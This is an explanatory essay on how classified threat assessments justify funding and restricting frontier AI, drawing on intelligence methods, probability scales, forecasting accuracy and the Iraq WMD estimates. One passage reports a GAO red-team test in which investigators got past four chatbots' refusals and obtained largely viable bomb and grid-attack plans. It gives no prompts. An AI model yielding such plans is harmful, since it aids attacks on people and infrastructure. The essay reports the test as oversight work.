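# Classified threat assessments as grounds for funding and restricting frontier AI

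## What a classified threat assessment is and who gets to see it

A threat assessment is an official judgement of what a rival, a group or a technology could do, how likely that is and how much harm it would cause. It is classified when the law restricts it to people who hold a security clearance and need the information for their work. Governments draw on these assessments when they decide how many missiles to buy, which computer chips firms may export and whether an AI system may go abroad, as in the June 2026 export-control order against two models from the AI company Anthropic. Taxpayers and the firms affected usually see only the decision and a few sentences of justification.

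Most assessments judge both capability and intent. Capability is what a rival or an AI model can do, whatever it intends. Intent is what a rival plans, or would choose, to do with its capabilities. In its public assessment of March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) judged that Iran, before that year's war, had built space-launch vehicles from which it could develop a militarily viable intercontinental missile by 2035, "should Tehran decide to do so". This describes Iran's capability and leaves its intent open. The assessment of al-Qaeda and Islamic State was nearly the opposite. Both groups still want to attack the United States, but years of military pressure have reduced their means of doing so. A reader who confuses capability with intent may fund defences against an attack nobody has planned.

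### Who writes the assessments

In the United States, classified threat assessments come from a group of agencies that includes the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. The Director of National Intelligence heads the group and is the president's principal intelligence adviser. The director's office includes the National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts and outside specialists that produces the most formal type of assessment, the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE).

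The Congressional Research Service's 2011 guide *Intelligence Estimates* describes how an NIE is written. The council circulates terms of reference that define the issues and divide up the drafting. One or more analysts write a draft, and senior officials from all the agencies then negotiate the text, which can take a long time. The agency heads and the director consider the result. An agency that disagrees can record its view in the text or in a footnote, but the conclusions count as the director's official position. NIEs are a small share of the thousands of assessments the agencies write each year, most of which are shorter and quicker to produce.

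Congress also requires an annual report on worldwide threats, and the agencies publish an unclassified version of it. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, presented the 2026 edition to the Senate intelligence committee on 18 March, alongside the heads of the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the NSA. The next day, she told the House committee that she was giving the agencies' assessment, not her personal views (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*).

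The distinction between assessing a threat and choosing a policy has become harder to keep in AI. Jay Clayton succeeded Gabbard in August 2026, and in October President Trump also put him in charge of a new federal AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). Clayton now oversees the agencies that assess foreign AI programmes and also coordinates the policy that draws on their assessments. This does not imply anything improper, but it gives outsiders less reason to treat the assessments and the policy as independent.

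In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Committee, a Cabinet Office group of agency heads and senior officials, agrees assessments for ministers. A separate government body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests advanced AI models and publishes many of its results.

### What classification protects

American presidents set most of the rules on secrecy by executive order, and Congress adds some by statute. The governing text is the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), according to *Exemption 1*, a guide to public-records law from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Under the order, an official may classify information only if the official has the authority to classify; the government owns the information, controls it or had it produced; the information falls into one of eight categories; and the official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure could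 reasonably be expected to cause.

The classification level depends on how much damage disclosure could be expected to do to national security: "Confidential" means damage, "Secret" means serious damage, and "Top Secret" means exceptionally grave damage. The eight categories of information that can be classified include military plans, information from foreign governments, weapons of mass destruction, and intelligence sources and methods, which are the people, devices and techniques that produce intelligence. Much of the secrecy around rival states protects sources and methods. For example, if an American official quotes what someone said at a five-person meeting in a foreign ministry, the ministry has only five people to investigate.

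Two further categories that matter for AI are scientific, technological and economic matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure. A government test that shows how a model breaks into a power company's network could plausibly fall under both. Because of the ownership condition, however, officials cannot use this order to classify what a company learns about its own model, on its own machines, merely because it is alarming. Officials may also classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if the combination reveals a connection that the separate items do not. So a list that matches published weaknesses in several models to particular targets might qualify even though every entry on it is public.

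The order limits what officials can classify and for how long. They may not classify information to hide a violation of law or an administrative error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, or to restrain competition. If they significantly doubt the need for secrecy, they are supposed to leave the information unclassified. They must also set a date or event for release, normally within ten years and for most information within twenty-five. These constraints are real, but insiders are best placed to enforce them. Someone who already holds the information lawfully can challenge its status and appeal to a panel of officials from several departments. A member of the public can request the record under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency can refuse if it has properly classified the record.

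### Who may read the result

A security clearance alone does not entitle someone to read a classified assessment. Under the 2009 order, an agency head or delegate must find the reader eligible, and the reader must sign a nondisclosure agreement and need to know the particular information. An analyst cleared to Top Secret who works on Russian submarines is not entitled to read a Top Secret paper on Chinese chip factories. For exceptionally vulnerable information, a few senior officials can set up special access programmes that limit access to even fewer people.

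A finished National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) goes to the president, senior policymakers and the House and Senate intelligence committees. Other committees, such as the armed services committees, sometimes receive it too. Members of Congress have access because of their office and don't go through a security clearance process, but their aides do.

Even senior legislators who can read a classified assessment may lack the information they need to judge it. National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs) deal with foreign developments and do not compare foreign forces with American ones. Late in 1990, other intelligence assessments with the same gap led senators to expect a war against Iraq to last at least six months and cause heavy casualties. According to the Congressional Research Service, several members of the Senate intelligence committee, including its chairman, David Boren, voted against authorising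 the war largely on that basis, as did Sam Nunn, who chaired the armed services committee. The ground war ended within days. A former staffer complained that the intelligence committee had never received information on American capabilities and did not know, for example, that the plan included stealth aircraft.

Company staff with clearances can also receive classified material in the ordinary way, and in an emergency that threatens life or the homeland, an agency head may disclose it to people without clearances. AI developers now have a more specific route. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), issued by President Trump on 2 June 2026 and published in the Federal Register, directs several departments to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves officials to decide when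 to share them.

### Intelligence about a rival, tests of a model

Officials may justify an AI policy with either of two kinds of secret evidence. One is intelligence about a rival state, such as what China's laboratories can build, how many chips they have and what its leaders want. Analysts piece this together from human sources, intercepted communications, satellite images and open publications. The other comes from government tests of a model, in which investigators try to make it do something harmful.

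In the March 2026 report, the U.S. Intelligence Community gave a sample of its conclusions from intelligence. It called China the most capable competitor in AI and wrote that China aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030. It mentioned China's talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships. It did not show how it knew China's aim or say how close it thought China was to achieving it, but it offered policymakers more "in a classified setting".

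In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, published the results of covert tests it ran that spring on Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT (MeriTalk, *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, 2026). Investigators randomly assigned two of the systems to a scenario with an explosive device and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four systems resisted at first by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts. The investigators got around each system's safeguards in less than twelve hours and assembled plans that GAO, after consulting experts, judged largely viable.

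Intelligence reports and model tests have different weaknesses. A human source may lie, a rival may plant a document for the agencies to find, and no outsider can reproduce an intercepted conversation. Tests are easier to repeat, provided another team has the same model version and prompts. But GAO's investigators drew on outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together, so the results reflect their skill as well as the models'. GAO also agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the tests did not support comparisons among the systems. Anthropic could raise these points because a developer knows its own product and has reason to dispute findings about it, whereas a rival government's denial of a claim about its weapons persuades hardly anyone.

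Secrecy about intelligence mostly protects the source, while secrecy about an AI test mostly keeps people from copying the method. A GAO official explained that the office left out the prompts and attack instructions for safety reasons, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The office didn't need to classify this material to withhold it, and much of the secrecy about AI is similarly informal or comes from commercial confidentiality.

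The American government has planned for classified testing of AI models since at least October 2024. A presidential memorandum of that month, as described by Pistillo and Stix (2024) in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, gave the US AI Safety Institute the job of unclassified testing and told other agencies to build up classified testing alongside it. Pistillo and Stix, both at the research organisation Apollo Research, went further and proposed that government institutes tighten the protection of test information as a model's abilities approached an agreed danger threshold, and classify it if necessary. The security argument for this is strong, but the proposal would also take the evidence out of public view at about the point where a government might start using it to restrict a model.

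### Evidence, conclusion, standard, order

"The assessment is secret" can mean several things, and an invented case helps to separate them. Suppose a government tests a model called Heron.

The evidence is the logs from forty trials. Heron broke into a replica of a water company's control system in nine of them. The conclusion is a short finding that Heron would let an unskilled criminal cut off a small town's water. The standard is a rule that any model which succeeds in more than one trial in five needs an export licence. The order is a letter requiring Heron's developer to stop serving foreign customers until it has that licence.

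The government can publish the order, the conclusion, the standard or the logs and withhold the rest. If it publishes only the order, foreign customers learn that they have lost access to Heron and can guess why. If it publishes only the conclusion, people learn that Heron is dangerous, but not whether it succeeded in nine of forty trials or one of four hundred. Publishing only the standard would let other developers test their own models against it, but a careless developer could tune its model to score just below the line. Publishing only the logs would let outside engineers check the finding, but not whether the government treats other models the same way, and it would also let criminals read them.

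Real governments also mix these. In the March 2026 report, the American agencies projected that the number of missiles able to threaten the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, but they didn't include the evidence. GAO published its conclusion and a summary of the evidence without the working details. Executive Order 14409 is public in the Federal Register, but the standard it calls for is classified.

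A frontier model is ordinarily one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, but the order defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber capabilities reach the classified threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Participation is voluntary so far. A developer may offer the government up to thirty days' access before releasing such a model to other trusted partners, and the order rules out reading its provisions as a licensing requirement. The White House finished the framework for this access in August 2026 but would not disclose it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Under export law, however, the Commerce Department can require a licence for a given export by sending a single firm a private notice called an "is-informed letter". In that case, even the restriction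 itself may stay secret.

A decision based on hidden evidence still gives the public some information. If officials restrict a model only when its tests look bad, a restriction is evidence of bad tests. If they would have restricted it anyway, to please an ally or punish a company, the restriction is weak evidence about the tests, and outsiders may not be able to tell which case they are seeing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on institutional faith when they could have verifiable evidence. Most people cannot have such evidence when an assessment is classified, which leaves the question of what they can reasonably conclude from the decision itself.

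## How analysts estimate what a rival can do and what it intends

Outsiders can't inspect a classified threat assessment, so what they can conclude from a decision based on one depends partly on how reliable such assessments usually are. The methods for writing them are largely public, and researchers have compared some past assessments with what happened.

### From reports to a judgement

Sherman Kent chaired the CIA board that produced National Intelligence Estimates from 1952 to 1967. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he described an officer briefing colleagues on photographs from a reconnaissance flight. The officer first reports that a country has a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which the photographs plainly show. He adds that it is almost certainly a military airfield. The evidence is circumstantial, since it consists of only military aircraft being parked there,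 and Kent thought it made the case about 90% of the way. Finally, the officer says that the country may lengthen the runway and use the field as a strategic base. This may be unknowable, because the country's leaders may not have decided yet. Kent observed that the most important passages in intelligence writing contain far more such judgements and guesses than facts like the runway.

*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence usually called ICD 203, sets out how American analysts should get from reports to a judgement. Analysts describe each source, including its access, its motives, the age of its information and the chance that the rival planted it. They separate what the reports contain from the assumptions they use to fill gaps, and explain what would follow if an important assumption were wrong. In Kent's example, an analyst might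 be assuming that civilian aircraft never use the airfield. Analysts must also consider other explanations, such as a factory that tests military planes there, and name the signs that would change their minds. Then they state how likely the judgement is to be true and, separately, how confident they are in the evidence and reasoning behind it.

Likelihood and confidence are easy to confuse. Two people can both put a coin's chance of heads at 50%, one with high confidence because they have examined the coin and tossed it a thousand times, and the other with very little because they have never seen it. ICD 203 bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't take "high confidence" to mean "very likely".

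Words for likelihood have caused misunderstandings for decades. In March 1951, an estimate described a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, a disagreement they had not noticed while negotiating the sentence.

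Kent proposed a fixed scale on which "probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points. Some colleagues liked it, some laughed, and others objected that it gave language a false precision. But Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey that found much disagreement about what such expressions meant, though there was general agreement on "probable" and its equivalents. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military reviewers thought the plan had about a 30% chance of success but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he took as encouragement. ICD 203 now requires analysts to use a scale much like Kent's.

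| Permitted terms | Chance |
|---|---|
| almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely; probable | 55–80% |
| very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

Each term still covers a wide range of probabilities. If an official announces that a rival is "likely" to have a weapon, the analysts may have meant anything from slightly better than even odds to four to one.

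Judging whether an assessment meets the standards is also hard. In *Better Together*, fifteen raters applied criteria based on ICD 203 to 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual ratings were unreliable even after training, and the paper recommends using groups of at least three raters. Following the standards does not guarantee accuracy either. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that the profession's norms came largely from respected insiders and that nobody systematically tested whether they improved judgement. An official's public assurance that an assessment followed proper procedure is therefore weaker than it sounds.

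### Why intent is harder to estimate

Intentions can change faster than capabilities. A government can decide within hours not to use the runway in Kent's example, but the runway will still be there next month. Intentions are also easier to hide. A missile force needs factories, bases and exercises, while a plan to use it may be unwritten and known only to a few people who have good reason to lie.

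A rival's intentions may also depend on what we do. Kent illustrated his scale with the statement that Fidel Castro, Cuba's leader, was unlikely to try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane before November 1965. Whether he would try depended partly on how often the United States sent U-2s over Cuba. Similarly, a state that sees its neighbour arming may arm in response, and each can then point to the other's weapons as proof of hostile intent. When a government acts on an assessment, its actions can help make the assessment true, or they can prevent the predicted attack and make the assessment look mistaken.

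When analysts lack evidence about what a rival's leaders think, they may assume that the leaders reason as they would themselves, which is called mirror-imaging. In September 1962, Kent's board judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to station nuclear missiles in Cuba. The analysts believed that Moscow had never put such missiles on foreign soil, and they expected it to recognize how dangerous the American reaction could be. Soviet ships were already delivering the missiles. The estimate sensibly described what a cautious government would do, but Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was willing to take the risk.

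Worst-case reasoning avoids the question of intent by assuming that a rival will do all the harm it can. Military planners have some reason for this, since a new air-defence system takes years to build and a rival's intentions may change sooner. But each added worst-case assumption makes the overall estimate less likely to be true. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a rival has as many missiles as analysts fear, the same chance that they are as accurate as feared, and the same chance that its crews are as well trained. If these are independent, the chance that all three are true is one in a thousand, yet a briefing that assumes all three may still present the result as a prudent estimate. American fears of a "missile gap" in the late 1950s show how expensive such an error can be, since the supposed Soviet lead didn't exist.

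Leaders and intelligence agencies also look at different evidence. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how British officials judged Nazi Germany's long-term intentions in the 1930s, and how American officials judged the Soviet Union's under Carter and during Reagan's second term. The agencies mostly inferred intentions from weapons, which they had the staff and expertise to count. Britain's Chiefs of Staff had long assumed that Germany would not choose to fight until it was ready. In April 1938, they estimated that it would not be ready before January 1942, but it invaded Poland in September 1939.

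Political leaders gave more weight to personal impressions. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, relied on his meetings with Adolf Hitler and on Hitler's private assurances. Reagan changed his view of Soviet intentions partly because of his meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev. This worked much better for Reagan than for Chamberlain, but neither man could have known beforehand whether his counterpart could be trusted. Other officials hardly changed their minds. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, still considered the Soviet Union expansionist after Gorbachev had made costly concessions.

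Yarhi-Milo also found circular reasoning in the American estimates. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to forecast Soviet forces, then used those forecasts as evidence of Soviet intentions. She did not find leaders using National Intelligence Estimates to reach their conclusions about Soviet intentions in either Cold War case, so a president who cites secret intelligence about what a rival wants may have formed his view on other grounds. Her three cases all involved Western democracies and can't support a general law, and she didn't try to establish who had judged the adversary correctly.

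### What one piece of evidence is worth

Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a rival is running a secret crash programme to build a new weapon. They then notice that the rival's leading specialists have stopped publishing. (The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that work on nuclear fission had vanished from Western journals, and wrote to Stalin in 1942 urging him to start work on a bomb.) The analysts estimate a 90% chance of seeing this sign if the programme exists and a 60% chance if it doesn't, since scientists also stop publishing when they move to private firms or research rules change. These figures are illustrative.

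Imagine a hundred such cases. In twenty there is a programme, and the sign appears in eighteen of them. In the other eighty there is none, but the sign appears in forty-eight. So the analysts would see the sign in sixty-six cases, and only eighteen of those would involve a programme. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the same result:

(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.18 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 27%

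The estimate rises only from 20% to about 27%, even though specialists fall silent in 90% of real programmes, because they would also fall silent 60% of the time without one. If that 60% were 10%, the same observation would raise the estimate to 69%. An official could truthfully announce that the agencies had seen what they would expect from a secret programme, and leave out that they would probably have seen it anyway. In AI, silence may be very weak evidence of a government's plans, because companies often keep their methods to themselves for commercial reasons.

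The starting estimate matters just as much. Someone who began at 50% would reach 60% after seeing the same sign, so two honest analysts can read the same file and disagree about whether a programme probably exists. A second report adds evidence only if it is at least partly independent of the first. If two agencies are unknowingly paying the same informant, they have one piece of evidence and may count it twice.

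The absence of an expected sign is also evidence. If the specialists had kept publishing, the estimate would have fallen to about 6%. Analysts who report every suspicious sign but ignore expected signs that never appeared will gradually overestimate the threat, even if each report is accurate.

### When a small probability is enough

A government doesn't have to believe that a threat is probable before acting on it. People insure their houses against fires they don't expect. Let p be the probability of the harm, L the loss it would cause and C the cost of preventing it. If the government does nothing, its expected loss is p × L. If it acts and the action works, it pays C. So it should act when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently:

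**act if p is greater than C/L**

Suppose that countering the rival's programme would cost $10 billion and that the programme, if real, would cause $50 billion of damage. The government should then act only if the probability that the programme is real exceeds 20%. It should act at 27% but not at 6%, so whether the specialists stopped publishing can change the decision.

Now suppose the damage would be $10 trillion. The threshold falls to 0.1%, so the government should act whether the probability is 27%, 6% or 1%, and the evidence no longer affects the decision. The decision depends almost entirely on the $10 trillion figure and the claim that the probability is above 0.1%.

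Outsiders can't check that claim while the assessment is secret, and insiders may not be able to either. ICD 203's lowest band runs from 1% to 5%, so its official terms don't distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million. No one could learn to make such estimates reliably from experience, because thousands of comparable cases would be needed to show whether an analyst who says "one in a thousand" is usually right. The size of the loss is often easier to discuss in public, because citizens don't need to read classified intelligence to argue about how much damage a pandemic or an attack on the electrical grid would do.

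According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said after the attacks of September 2001 that if there were a 1% chance of Pakistani scientists helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were a certainty. A 1% chance of a nuclear attack does justify spending a great deal to prevent it, but it doesn't justify responding as if the chance were 100%, because the harm and expense of the response still matter. A war involves far more of both than guarding a laboratory, so it needs a correspondingly higher probability to justify it.

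The rule also assumes that acting prevents the whole loss. If acting prevents only half of it, the threshold doubles. If acting provokes the rival into starting the programme the government feared, that harm belongs in C. Officials who present only a very large L and a p above zero leave out the parts of the calculation most likely to weaken their case.

### How often analysts turn out to be right

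A single forecast is hard to judge, because an event with a 70% chance will fail to happen three times in ten. Researchers therefore need many forecasts with clear probabilities and known outcomes, and secrecy makes these scarce. Most intelligence organisations don't track the accuracy of their own forecasts, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021).

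A Canadian government unit covering the Middle East and Africa was an exception, because its analysts attached numerical probabilities to forecasts in their internal drafts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied the unit's work from March 2005 to December 2011. They collected 3,881 judgements by fifteen analysts, set aside those that were conditional or explained events instead of predicting them, and had two outside experts record the outcomes. After they removed forecasts without numbers or clear outcomes, and a few others, 1,514 remained.

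The analysts' forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each forecast and the outcome, was 0.074. A perfect score is zero, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Their main fault was underconfidence. When they gave an event a 75% chance, a forecast of 90% would have been more accurate. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers.

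The researchers had excluded about a fifth of the numerical forecasts as too vague to have a clear outcome, which could have made these figures look better than they should. When they added these forecasts back with middling scores, the average worsened only to 0.090. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts, were able to code 2,013 of them, and again found good accuracy with underconfidence. They also found no support for the idea that the analysts had done well mainly because their topics were easy.

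It is unclear how far these results apply to a secret weapons programme. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) pointed out in *Judging political judgment* that 96% of the forecasts in the first Canadian study covered less than a year. Experts had also rated the difficulty of the questions after learning the answers, when events tend to look more predictable than they were. And the Brier score counts a missed catastrophe the same as any other miss, so an analyst who was wrong only once, about the outbreak of a world war, would have an excellent average.

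The Canadian study did not score judgements about the present, such as "this rival already has a secret programme", or conditional ones, such as "if we restrict chip exports, the rival will build its own". Governments often restrict technology based on both kinds. The closest evidence comes from Nicholas Miller, who analysed 199 judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons in American National Intelligence Estimates. According to *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), he found that the judgements were quite overconfident at first and improved over time.

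The people who read assessments may be worse judges of uncertainty than the people who write them. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* reports a survey of 1,894 officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, nearly all of them students at advanced military colleges. They estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true. When they put the chance at 90%, the statement was true only 57% of the time. They were also more prone to believe false statements than to reject true ones, which in an assessment of a rival would mean seeing threats that aren't there. The respondents answered quickly, and officials presumably take more care over real decisions. Still, two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence, which suggests that few had received such training before.

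### Errors in both directions

The most damaging errors barely affect an average score. American assessments of the Soviet Union included both false alarms and serious misses.

In 1976, George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let outside specialists examine the classified evidence behind the official estimates. The panel on Soviet strategic objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B. Its members argued that CIA analysts counted weapons and then assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. They thought Soviet doctrine and history showed that these leaders wanted superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war.

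The criticism had some basis, since official estimates in the 1960s had repeatedly understated how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would build, and analysts do project their own thinking onto rivals. But once Team B's members had reached a view of Soviet intent, they used it to fill gaps in the evidence about capability. They found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one that American intelligence had missed. Failing to find a system doesn't change the probability that it exists if a rival can hide it perfectly, but in most other circumstances it should lower that probability, as with the specialists who keep publishing. The panel also expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had fewer than half that number.

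The official analysts were not much better. A 1989 CIA review found that their estimates from 1974 to 1986 had consistently overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its intercontinental forces. Team B, the second team brought in, exposed some of the CIA's assumptions, but its members had been chosen partly for their pessimism about Moscow, and they pushed the argument further towards overestimation.

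Analysts can also underestimate a rival, as they did with the first Soviet atomic bomb. In a memorandum dated 20 September 1949, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union could have a bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest and most probably by mid-1953. The Soviet Union had already tested one on 29 August. American aircraft had collected radioactive debris from the explosion, and President Truman announced the test three days after the memorandum. Nobody had seriously doubted that Stalin wanted a bomb. The analysts misjudged capability, which is supposedly easier to assess than intent, partly because they underestimated how much uranium the Soviet Union could obtain.

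American agencies suspected that the Soviet Union was violating the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, but they missed the scale of the violation. After signing the treaty, the Soviet Union expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly questioned this explanation in 1980, but some respected American scientists found it plausible. Western governments began to grasp that the programme employed tens of thousands of people only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Satellites that could count missile silos were of little help, because a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much the same from above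 as one that grows them for weapons.

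## How an assessment changes on its way to the public

Analysts can state their doubts in a classified estimate, but these often disappear before the judgement reaches the public. Several people shorten or repeat the judgement along the way, mostly for ordinary reasons, and secrecy rules stop those who know what is missing from revealing it.

### Where the caveats go

Heron, the invented AI model from earlier, broke into a replica of a water company's control system in nine of forty trials. The testers had given it a working password, and nobody was guarding the replica. One of the three engineers who reviewed the logs thought a real company would have stopped Heron every time. The full test report includes all of this.

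A one-page summary has less room, so its writer says only that Heron can break into water systems under some conditions. An official with two minutes to brief a minister leaves out "under some conditions". The minister tells a legislator in private that Heron broke into a water system, the legislator repeats this in a speech, and a newspaper quotes the speech accurately. Although nobody has lied, readers now think that an AI model attacked a real water company.

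Reviewing an assessment for secrets can also remove its caveats. Facts that limit a finding, such as the password in Heron's case or reliance on one informant, would often expose sources and methods. A reviewer who follows the rules may therefore remove these facts but leave in the claim they qualified.

Presidents get shortened versions too. The *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry into the intelligence on Iraq, criticised the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles that the president receives each morning. There was little room for doubt in the articles and none in their headlines. Frequent reports on one subject also seemed to confirm one another, even when they all came from the same source.

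### Two versions of the Iraq estimate

In September 2002, as the Bush administration argued for war with Iraq, members of the Senate intelligence committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on the country's weapons. Intelligence agencies wrote it in weeks, though such estimates commonly take months. On 4 October, about a week before Congress voted on the war, the CIA released an unclassified version known as the white paper. It was 28 pages long, compared with 90 for the classified estimate, according to Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Bush Speech Overstated Iraq Report; al-Qaida Link Wasn't Definite*.

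The White House released excerpts from the classified text in July 2003, four months after the invasion. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reprints them. Jessica Mathews and Jeff Miller compared the classified and public versions in the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004).

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
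|---|---|---|
| Making chemical weapons | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four named agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production", "probably including" the same four |
| Chemical stocks | "Little specific information", but probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly 500 | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Biological weapons | "We judge" that Iraq has some and could quickly make more | Iraq has some and could quickly make more, for use "potentially against the US Homeland" |
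| Drones | Probably for spreading biological agents; the Air Force's intelligence director disagrees | No mention of the Air Force's disagreement |
| Nuclear programme | Most agencies think Iraq has restarted it; State Department analysts find the evidence inadequate | The view of "most analysts", with no dissenting agency named |
| Attacks on the United States | Iraq seems to be holding back, but would probably try if the regime feared for its survival; low confidence | Left out |

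Mathews and Miller found that "we judge" or "we assess" had disappeared from five key findings. (Their own quotation of the public sentence on chemical production leaves out everything from "probably including" onward, though those words qualified only which agents Iraq was making, not whether it was making any.) Staff of the Senate intelligence committee later asked why the phrases were missing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, intelligence officials replied that they had removed them "purely for stylistic reasons", because the white paper was meant to represent the whole government and "we" seemed out of place. This may be true, but they could have fixed the style by writing "the intelligence agencies judge".

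Nobody has explained the added words about the American homeland. A committee aide told reporters that neither George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, nor the official who oversaw the estimate knew who had inserted them. The confusion came partly from how officials produced the white paper. They started it in May 2002 at the National Security Council's request, months before anyone asked for the estimate, and then merged it with declassified parts of the estimate.

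The white paper's most important omission was the agencies' view of when Iraq might attack the United States. They thought Iraq was avoiding terrorist attacks there for fear of strengthening Washington's case for war, but would probably attempt them if the regime believed that an attack threatening its survival was imminent. They were therefore warning that a war might provoke the attacks it was supposed to prevent, although they had low confidence in their ability to judge this.

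The estimate would have been wrong even if the white paper had kept every caveat. The agencies had high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but the Iraq Survey Group, the American team that searched the country after the invasion, found no significant stocks of either. A citizen who read all 90 pages of the estimate in October 2002 would probably have believed that Iraq had these weapons. The white paper misled the public more about Iraq's nuclear programme and intentions, where the agencies were divided or unsure.

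### The aluminium tubes

Most of the nuclear argument about Iraq concerned aluminium tubes. In March 2001, American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a high-strength alloy, and they later examined samples from an intercepted shipment. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium for bombs. They became more confident of this because the Army's specialists in conventional weapons thought the tubes were a poor choice for rockets.

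The Department of Energy, which had most of the government's nuclear expertise, disagreed. Its analysts thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely to be bodies for 81-millimetre artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed, as did the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body whose inspectors had dismantled Iraq's earlier nuclear programme. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. CIA analysts answered that the rockets were probably a cover story. The WMD Commission pointed out that this made the theory almost impossible to disprove, because evidence against it also counted as support.

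The classified estimate set out the agencies' disagreement. The Energy Department believed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme, but based this on evidence other than the tubes. The State Department's bureau was not convinced that the tubes were for a nuclear programme or that Iraq was restarting one. The white paper instead reported what "most analysts" believed. This was accurate as a count of agencies but a poor guide to expertise, because the majority on the tubes included specialists in intercepted communications and satellite images, while the government's main nuclear specialists were in the minority.

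Officials speaking in public left out even more. On 8 September 2002, before the estimate existed, Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, told CNN that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann cites this in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004) as a claim that analysts had already discredited. He includes the CIA among the sceptics, apparently by mistake, because the WMD Commission, which had access to the agencies' files, found that the CIA held to the centrifuge theory until the war.

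The Iraq Survey Group concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes Iraq had tried to import. Some of its evidence did not fit this conclusion well, since Iraq had accepted lower-quality local tubes for its rockets while still trying to import more precise ones. The group attributed this largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors.

### What the Senate committee and the Butler Review found

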